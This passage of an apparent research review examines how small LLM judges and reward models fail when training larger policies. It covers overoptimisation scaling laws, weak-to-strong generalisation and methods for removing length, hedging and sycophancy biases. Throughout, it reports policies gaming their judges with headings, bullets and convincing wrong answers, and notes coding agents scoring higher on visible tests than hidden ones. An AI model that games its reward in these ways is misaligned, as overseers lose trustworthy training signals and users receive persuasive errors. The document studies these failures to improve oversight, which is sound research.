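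Formatting mattered much less for the Llama policy than for the Qwen policy under the same judge, so a judge's bias alone doesn't determine the outcome. The policies also differ in what they write at the start and in how easily they can improve in other ways.

The Qwen policy with the Qwen judge gives the clearest evidence that policies learn these habits. At step 100, the formatting share was −20%, meaning the gold judges rewarded the policy's formatting more than the tiny judge did. By step 600, it was +35%. Best-of-n selection from the starting policy produced no unearned reward from formatting, even with 256 candidates, so a static test of that policy's answers would have missed the problem.

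Length and the removable features together account for at most about half of the unearned reward. The two estimates overlap, and the length estimate is only a correlation. Some of the rest probably comes from differences in content, such as invented details, which a program can't remove without rewriting the answer.

Larger public models show a similar change. Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of answers with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed level in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

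### Why sycophancy didn't grow

In the same experiment, the researchers tested regressive sycophancy by repeating the factual questions and adding that the user thought a particular wrong answer was right. Among answers that chose either the right option or the suggested wrong one, the suggestion raised the share of wrong choices by 57 percentage points for the starting Qwen policy and 64 for the starting Llama policy. After training, the rise was between 49 and 67 points, and no policy's figure had changed by more than 9 points. The figure for the Llama policy trained with the Llama judge is very uncertain because that policy rarely chose an answer.

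Both judges gave an answer that followed the wrong suggestion roughly the same score as one that didn't, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations. The gold judges scored the sycophantic answer 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The first two judges therefore scored sycophantic answers too high, but didn't favor them over the other answers.

Wang and colleagues distinguish these two cases. Unearned reward persists if a judge merely fails to detect it, but training increases it if the judge gives higher scores for it. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which training favours neither correct nor sycophantic answers if both have the same distribution of scores.

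In practice the scores are never exactly equal. With a multiplier of 0.005, the formula given earlier for refusals implies that a constant score difference of 0.18 would multiply the odds of sycophancy by e^36 if training on such prompts continued to its optimum. The observed policies were far from that optimum. Sycophancy may have stayed level partly because few training prompts contained a false suggestion, so the policy had little opportunity to learn from the small score differences. The researchers expect sycophancy to grow under a judge that rewards agreement.

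### The same failure with larger models

All the policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, about the same as the two judges that score them. A much stronger policy might find other ways to raise its score.

Two studies report similar failures in larger policies. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B policy on mathematics, using a rule-based checker backed up by a 1.5B judge that they had trained to compare answers with the correct ones. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose well above the reward GPT-4o would have given, and performance later collapsed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained 4B to 8B policies on general requests. Judges that scored without reasoning first, the smallest of which was 1.7B, gave steadily higher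 rewards while a much larger gold judge began to give lower ones.

The problem can also occur with a large judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a 4B Qwen policy trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information. GPT-4o set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. It also graded the policy's answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the policy never trained on. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers. Within a few hundred more steps, it accepted about 95%.

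The policy hadn't learned the facts. At the end of training, Su checked its responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o accepted 47 of them (31.3%), but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the correct answer, compared with 8.0% before training. About 40 of the accepted responses lacked the correct answer. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve. The policy had adopted a format with headings, bullets, bold text and a section of supposed background information.

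Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to other policies' answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then accepted 11 to 12 percentage points more of them on SimpleQA. This suggests a bias towards formatting, but GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while rewriting them, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewrites contained the correct answer.

GPT-4o was given the correct answer each time, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its mistakes. The format also worked on questions outside the training set. A policy can reuse a persuasive format on every factual question, though it needs new knowledge to answer each one correctly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them.

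The failure appeared in only one of the 16 runs in Su's original comparison, which covered four policies and four mixtures of training data. Su later replaced the long marking instructions with a short prompt to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and did not see the failure again in many further runs.

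## How much depends on the judge's ability, and how much on the gap to the model it trains?

A policy might exploit a weak judge for either of two reasons. On the *judge account*, how quickly a policy exploits the judge depends on the judge's own ability, because the judge's mistakes are there from the start and any policy trained on its scores will eventually find them. On the *gap account*, exploitation depends on the judge's ability relative to the policy's, because a more capable policy can write convincing errors that the judge can't detect.

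If the judge account is right, a developer can test a judge once and learn roughly how much training it will withstand, whatever policy it trains. If the gap account is right, a judge that worked for last year's policy may fail with this year's more capable one, and a tiny judge is a poor choice for training any highly capable model.

Many experiments can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap, because a weaker judge also leaves a wider gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a training run without debate in which a small Gemini model judged a larger one, the policy, on competition-style mathematics. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The same policy reached 77.3% when trained on checked answers.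 Weakening the judge further made the exploitation faster, as both explanations predict. A better test would keep the judge and change the policy, or compare judges of different ability that have similar gaps to their policies.

### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then used each judge to select answers from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

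Under best-of-n selection, the gold reward R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Beyond that point, drawing more candidates makes the chosen answers worse.

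Suppose one judge has α = 1 and β = 0.2. Quality peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt to reach. For a second judge with the same α but half the β, the peak is twice as high and comes at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion candidates per prompt. Nobody would draw that many, so a developer using the second judge would never see quality decline.

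Gao and colleagues found that both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. β was smaller for larger judges, so quality peaked later. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), in which α was nearly the same for every judge and β depended on size. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted results well at 60,000.

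They suggest that β mostly reflects what happens when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, a judge may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. On this view, larger judges have a lower β because their scores remain reliable over a wider range of answers.

All of this fits the judge account, but the most direct evidence against the gap account comes from Gao and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a larger policy of 6 billion parameters. Its gold reward started higher and rose less, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The difference between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both policies. These results came from a 12-million-parameter judge, which is far smaller than either policy. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter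 judge, which is between the two policies in size.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, though, and both were models of the GPT-3 generation. They warn that their policies weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a judge, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve predicted win rates about twice as accurately as a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller policies extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Low capacity can therefore cause overoptimization even when there is no separate judge for the policy to surpass in ability.

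### How far a given number of comparisons can take a judge

A judge's ability depends on its training data as well as its size. Gao and colleagues found that judges of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that larger judges didn't pass this threshold much earlier. They couldn't find an equally clean law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed:

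σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, and M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data. The last quantity, p, is the share of all possible answers that would be candidates for a given prompt. It stands for how much a comparison made on one prompt helps with another.

The formula combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can't raise its average reward by more than σ√(2K), however good the judge is. The second comes from the data: M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for the current prompt, and the judge has no information about any others. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the logarithm of 2pM limits how good an answer the judge can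 find.

If p = 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter, then with 600 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 13 and the ceiling is σ√(2 ln 13) = 2.26σ. With 300,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 6,001 and the ceiling is 4.17σ, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 84%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much optimisation the data can support. With 600 comparisons, the two limits meet at ln 13 = 2.6 nats, or about 35 candidates per prompt. With 300,000, they meet at 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 candidates. Optimising past the point where the limits meet can't raise the ceiling, and may do harm if the judge is imperfect.

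The formula includes neither the judge's size nor the policy's, partly because the model treats the comparisons as the judge's only source of information about quality. Real judges also have knowledge from the language models they start from, and a larger judge has more of it.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold judge. Each judge then selected from up to 8,192 answers by a 4-billion-parameter policy. A linear fit of each judge's highest gold reward against √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the 0.6B judge, 98.9% for the 1.7B judge and 97.2% for the 4B judge.

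These percentages measure how well the curve fits, so they don't mean that the smallest judge chose the best answers. For the 0.6B judge, a line in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the square-root formula. When about a third of the labels were reversed, the line in ln M fitted slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger judges.

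The 0.6B judge has less than a sixth of the policy's parameters, yet its gains from extra data followed much the same pattern as those of the judge that matched the policy's size. This is mild evidence that a tiny judge can usefully select from a larger policy's answers. However, the experiment used only one policy and didn't train it. The researchers either selected answers or reweighted a fixed pool of them, so the policy couldn't develop new kinds of errors.

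### A crossed experiment with 12 pairings

Haosen Wang designed the school mathematics experiment from the previous section to separate the two accounts. The full study paired eight judges with two policies, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion.

At the start of training, Wang set a threshold for each judge so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones passed the same threshold. The main measure compares the rise in the false-positive rate with the largest rise possible:

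fooled fraction = (current rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

For the smaller policy under a 7B judge, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%. This is 37% of the largest possible increase, (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.37, where a value of 1 would mean that every wrong answer passed.

The next table shows seven of the 12 pairings. AUC, measured before policy training begins, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The last two columns cover steps 101 to 150.

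| Policy | Judge | AUC at start | Wrong answers accepted at start, % | Wrong answers accepted later, % | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27 | 86 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16 | 47 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.70 | 55 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.68 | 56 | 98 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.81 | 36 | 78 | 0.65 |
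| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.87 | 22 | 54 | 0.41 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges resisted both policies much better. Tripling the policy's size had a smaller effect, and with the 3B judge, the larger policy ended with the *lower* fooled fraction.

Before running the 3B judge, Wang chose two comparisons for which the accounts predict different results. In the first, the 3B judge has 6.3 times the parameters of the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge has 4.9 times those of the 1.5B policy. Because the 3B judge has the larger gap, the gap account predicts that it should take at least as long to be fooled. Instead, its fooled fraction passed one half 3.5 times sooner and levelled off 0.40 higher. In the second comparison, the pair with the larger gap was again fooled sooner. The 1.5B judge with the 0.5B policy passed one half about twice as soon as the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy.

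Only one pairing, a 0.6B judge with a 1.5B policy, has a judge smaller than the policy it trains. Under this judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 61% to 46.5%, and the judge ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, including 97% of those cut off at the length limit. When Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training recipe did not cause the drop.

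This support for the gap account is weaker than it looks, because the 1.5B judge did no better with the same policy, whose accuracy fell to 43%. The 1.5B judge was already so easily fooled that a wider gap could hardly have made the final level worse. The 0.6B judge also comes from a newer model family and, though smaller than its policy, is not much worse at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems itself compared with the policy's 61%.

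### Why 12 pairings cannot settle the question

Across all 12 pairings, a higher starting AUC tended to go with a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). The fooled fraction's correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so the experiment can't formally show that AUC is the better predictor.

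The design makes it hard to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The second term is fixed for each policy, so AUC and the gap rank the judges identically within the seven pairings with the 0.5B policy and within the five with the 1.5B policy. Any evidence that separates them has to come from comparing the two policies, both of which are weak.

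A judge's measured ability, its AUC, also depends partly on whose solutions it scores. All four judges that scored both policies were worse at separating right from wrong solutions when the solutions came from the larger policy. The 1.5B judge's AUC, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.68. A fairer test would measure ability on a common set of solutions and use many more policies, including some far stronger than their judges.

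Results from the other judges show that size is a poor measure of ability. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37 under the 7B Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 under an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 under a 7B OLMo judge. The spread among these similarly sized judges is almost as large as the difference between the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 judges.

### Do stronger policies exploit the same judge sooner?

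The timing of exploitation in Wang's runs is mixed evidence on whether a larger gap leads to earlier exploitation. Under the 7B judge, the fooled fraction passed 0.5 after about 90 steps with the larger policy and 192 with the smaller one, as the gap account predicts. But it passed 0.3 at about the same time with both, and under the 3B judge it passed 0.3 later with the larger policy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the judge and the policy over a wider range in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. For each prompt, a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two short stories, and a generative judge with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose one. Training then made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two human-written stories had received more votes on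 Reddit.

The researchers compared policies by Elo rating. For judges that gave only a verdict, they fitted a formula in which doubling the judge's size added about 136 points, a lead that means winning about 69% of comparisons, and doubling the policy's size added about 176. Policies kept improving even when the judge was larger than the policy. The five best checkpoints of a 4B policy averaged 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge.

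The formula has six constants and summarises only 16 training runs, so it may not hold for other sizes. The gain from larger policies also doesn't show that they exploited the judge less, since a larger policy usually writes better stories to begin with.

Results with judges that reasoned before their verdict provide some support for the gap account. Under a 4B judge of this kind, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still close to their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 8B policy reached the highest peak of all around step 130, then declined. In one run with the 4B policy, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales aren't comparable, so only the directions matter. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's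 weaknesses sooner, but they didn't test this.

A stronger policy can also exploit its reward less, because it is better able to do the real task. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding agents' scores on visible tests exceed their scores on hidden ones. More capable models had a smaller excess, although even the strongest had some. Those agents faced test suites, not learned judges, and a judge that can't recognise good work gives a capable policy less incentive to produce it. Still, the result shows that greater ability in the policy can reduce exploitation as well as increase it, which the simple gap account leaves out.

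### When a more accurate judge is a worse trainer

The judge account holds only if some measure of a judge's ability predicts how well it trains a policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two judges with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. The story-writing experiment suggests that this isn't true of all judges.

On pairs of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight settings, the judges that gave only a verdict trained better policies. This table shows their advantage, based on each run's five best checkpoints:

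| Policy | Judge | Advantage of verdict-only judge, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |

The intervals allow for chance in the comparisons between stories but not for differences between training runs. The 0.6B judge's interval includes zero, so the reversal is clearer for the 1.7B judge.

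The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Comparing versions of a single judge avoids that problem. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at intervals during its training and trained a policy with each saved version. The step-250 version agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of human-written pairs and the step-300 version on 82.3%, but the policy trained with the step-250 version was better.

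One reason may be that held-out accuracy counts every mistake equally, while some mistakes do more harm in training. Confusing two mediocre stories does little harm, but if the judge always prefers a certain opening line, the policy can learn to use that line in every story. The pairs the judge has to score also change as the policy does, so its accuracy on human-written stories becomes a less reliable measure of its accuracy on those pairs.

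In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a simple linear student that learns from a weak supervisor's labels. They prove that the student's average squared error is the error it would make even with correct labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error it can reproduce. In their example, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other.

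These numbers fit a case in which each supervisor has a total error of 5, made up of 4 of one kind and 1 of another, and the student can reproduce only one kind. If the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, its total is 2 + 1 = 3 when it picks up the small error and 2 + 4 = 6 when it picks up the large one. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce one student that is better than they are and one that is worse. Li and Cai also show that unlimited unlabelled data can't always reveal which case applies, but a limited number of checked labels can. Their proof covers a linear model that imitates labels, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't explain the story-writing results.

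Those results depend heavily on the gold judge, which gives only a verdict and comes from the same model family as the others, so it may share more preferences with the verdict-only judges. A different model with 235 billion parameters showed no clear preference when it compared stories from the two kinds of training, choosing the story from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases. High gold ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line.

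### When a strong model outperforms its weak supervisor

Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* is more encouraging about weak supervisors. In the founding study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They compared this student with an equally large model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling:

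performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far smaller model. Adding a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised the figure to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only has to indicate which task the student should perform, using knowledge the student already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically for reward models, with a small two-layer network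 as the supervisor and a larger one as the student.

The effect of a wider gap between supervisor and student varied by task. On the language tasks, the share of the performance gap recovered rose with the student's size, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In chess, the share fell as students grew and was close to zero under the weakest supervisors.

The results were worst for the task closest to judging. When the student was trained as a reward model for ChatGPT, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

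A student can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. For regression, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the *misfit*, which is the student's error after training, measured against the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. So what the student fails to copy must be mostly the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai's analysis adds that if the student couldn't learn the task well even from correct labels, that shortfall reduces the gain and can leave the student worse than its supervisor.

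In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) labeled preference pairs with a 1B Llama judge and a 1.7B Qwen3 judge, then used the labels to train 8B reward models from the same families. They tested each reward model on new pairs from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same quality, such as harmlessness.

The gains were small and didn't always transfer to other datasets. One 8B Qwen3 student beat its 1.7B supervisor by 1.5 points on the dataset it had learned from, but by only 0.5 on another. A different student appeared to recover 1,538% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. Such a figure is possible when that gap is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. That student did slightly worse than its supervisor on one of the other datasets.

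Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels shifts the student away from generally useful features and towards quirks of one dataset. A penalty that kept the student's hidden states close to their original values often helped, in one case raising the student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. But one student still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on another dataset.

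These students learned from labels on answers that someone else had chosen. Burns and colleagues didn't study reinforcement learning, in which the policy searches for high-scoring answers and so makes the judge's rare mistakes much more important. Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in 1,000. In a fixed set of labels, those mistakes affect 0.1% of the examples, and a strong student may well not learn them. If the same judge picks the best of 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that it badly overrates at least one of them, and that answer is likely to be picked.

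## Can a small judge be corrected or backed up?

A developer who knows a small judge's biases can try to correct them, either by editing how the judge computes its score or by retraining it. Alternatively, the developer can leave the judge unchanged and rely less on its verdicts.

### Removing a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues corrected the five reward models in their bias tests without retraining them. Their method assumes that a judge represents a feature such as hedging as a direction in its hidden state. It has four steps:

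1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, such as a direct answer and the same answer with a hedge.
2. Run the answers through the judge and record the hidden state at the end of each one.
3. Average the hidden states of the answers with the feature, subtract the average for the answers without it, and scale the result to length 1. This *difference of means* is the direction p.
4. For each new answer, subtract the part of its hidden state h that lies along p, then pass the remainder, h − (p·h)p, to the scalar head.

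Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the head's weights are (1, 0.5) and p is (0.6, 0.8). A direct answer at (3.8, 3.4) scores 5.5. Its hedged version lies three units away along p, at (2, 1), and scores 2.5. Subtracting the part along p moves both answers to (0.8, −0.6), so both score 0.5.

Because the score is a weighted sum, removing p from every hidden state has the same effect as removing it once from the head's weights. The correction therefore adds no computation when the judge runs. It also can't supply information that the hidden state lacks.

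These are the results for the two Qwen3 judges, with a separate correction for each bias:

| Test | 0.6B, before | 0.6B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary right solutions, % | 79.3 | 78.9 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| Accuracy with padded right solutions, % | 67.5 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges, points | 30.6 | −1.5 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
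| Correlation of favoured confidence with correctness | 0.068 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| Spread of accuracy across answer positions, mathematics, points | 17.2 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

The length correction removed about three-quarters of the gap between ordinary and padded solutions for both the 0.6B judge and the old DeBERTa judge. The result was less useful for DeBERTa, whose accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Its scores no longer depended on length, but they still didn't separate right solutions from wrong ones. The correction also didn't help the 0.6B judge find right answers. When it picked the best of 64 solutions, its choice was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% before.

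After the correction, hedging a right answer no longer lowered the 0.6B judge's accuracy on average, but the correction may have made the judge prefer hedged answers. On academic knowledge, it chose a hedged wrong answer over a direct wrong one 82.9% of the time, up from 2.9%. That is the desired order, but a judge that generally prefers hedged answers would also rank hedged wrong answers above direct right ones, and Fein and colleagues did not test that comparison.

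The 0.6B judge's calibration improved only slightly. The judge's correlation of 0.146 accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks, compared with 15% for the corrected 8B judge. Removing a blanket preference for high confidence can only uncover information about correctness that is already in the hidden state, and the 0.6B judge's hidden state seems to contain little.

The result also depends on how much of each direction the correction removes. Subtracting one and a half times the component along each direction reduced the 0.6B judge's correlation to zero. For the 8B Skywork Llama judge, subtracting just the full component lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, while subtracting half of it left the correlation at 0.353. A developer therefore needs labelled questions to choose how much to subtract for each judge.

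The position correction barely helped the 0.6B judge, although it cut DeBERTa's spread in mathematics from 27.7 points to 4.3. Applying all the corrections together lowered the 0.6B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.7 points.

### Why this fails for sycophancy

To correct for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues computed a direction that separates agreement with the user's suggestion from disagreement. Removing it made the judges less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but often made them less likely to accept right ones too. In mathematics, the 0.6B judge's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 59.6% to 42.2%, and its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 69.1% to 24.7%, so the corrected judge accepted wrong suggestions more often than right ones.

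A single agreement direction does not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, so removing it discards both. A better correction would need a direction for unwarranted agreement alone, but the judges' hidden states barely distinguish the two.

Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into two groups. A linear correction reduces biases about length, hedging and position in at least some judges, but not sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles. They checked this division by training a linear classifier to detect each feature, removing the direction it used, and training a second classifier on what remained. A classifier that scores 0.5 does no better than chance.

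The score for hedging in the 0.6B judge fell from 1.00 to 0.52, so one direction held nearly all the linear information about hedging. The score for length fell only to 0.77, compared with 0.66 in the 8B Qwen3 judge. The smaller judge seems to spread information about length over several directions, which makes a single correction less complete.

The check doesn't support the division for writing style. The 0.6B judge's score on style fell from 0.85 to 0.53, much as it did for hedging, so by this measure alone the style preference looks removable. Fein and colleagues argue that a single correction can't remove it because it comes from many sources that vary with the prompt.

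### Reweighting the training data

*Patterning in Practice* changes the weight of each training pair and then retrains the judge. To choose the weights, the study samples many slightly altered copies of the trained judge. If the copies that do better on a given training pair tend to do worse on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should make the retrained judge worse on Hard. The study estimates this relationship for all 74,508 pairs, then solves for the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the penalty on Easy and lower it on Hard. About 5% of the weights are negative, and the study swaps the labels on those pairs.

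One run on a 9B Gemma judge also included a cruder alternative, which lowered a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer the preferred answer was:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Reweighted by patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

In the log-odds calculation used earlier for the Qwen3 judges, patterning cuts the style weight s from 1.14 to 0.44, while weighting by length alone reverses it to −0.55. The length-only judge has learned to prefer plain answers, which explains why it scores higher on Hard than on Easy. The correctness weight q also falls, from 0.82 to 0.61 with patterning and to 0.40 with length alone. These drops probably overstate the damage, because accuracy on Normal, where the styles match, fell by only 1.3 points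 with patterning and 3.3 with length alone.

The length-only version was tried only once, without tuning, so a gentler version might do better. The patterning result is more secure because it comes from five runs. On average, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat but only 0.3 points on code.

Average accuracy on RM-Bench hardly changed, so the method mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The exchange may still be worthwhile for training a policy, because a policy can try to raise its score by adding headings to wrong answers, and Hard comparisons measure whether that works. But the study used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, and used RewardBench 2 to help choose among settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

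Retraining a 2B Gemma judge with the weights computed for the 9B one also raised its score on Hard from 41.5% to 57.6%, but lowered its scores on Easy from 85.8% to 68.1% and on RewardBench 2 from 71.5% to 68.3%. The same weights raised an 8B Llama judge's score on Hard by only 2.8 points.

### Does the problem move elsewhere?

The main objection to all of these corrections is that removing one bias may lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this with a 3B-parameter policy and the 8B Skywork Llama judge. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted a penalty for each token from the judge's score. They trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

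With the strongest length penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

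The study's explanation is that length and confidence are linked. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score direct answers higher. Under a length penalty, deleting a hedge therefore reduces the penalty and also tends to raise the judge's score.

The strength of the link between features depends on the policy. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal across a policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.3. If a length penalty shortens answers by one standard deviation, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations, even if the judge gives no credit for confidence. In a policy where the two features are unrelated, the same penalty leaves confidence unchanged.

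A benchmark of fixed answers can't reveal this difference, because it doesn't include the trained policy's answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this point. It constructs four starting policies for which the same corrected judge gets identical benchmark results. Training improves the first policy without adding a new bias, improves the second but adds a new bias, adds a new bias to the third without improving it, and only lowers the quality of the fourth. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

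Correcting for length across prompts can strengthen a small judge's length preference among answers to the same prompt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates the trend between length and score across all prompts and subtracts it. On general prompts, this reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there the 0.6B Qwen3 judge went from a slight preference for longer answers (+0.088) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.228).

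The study recommends training or selecting with the judge before and after a correction, starting from at least two policies, and measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. It surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

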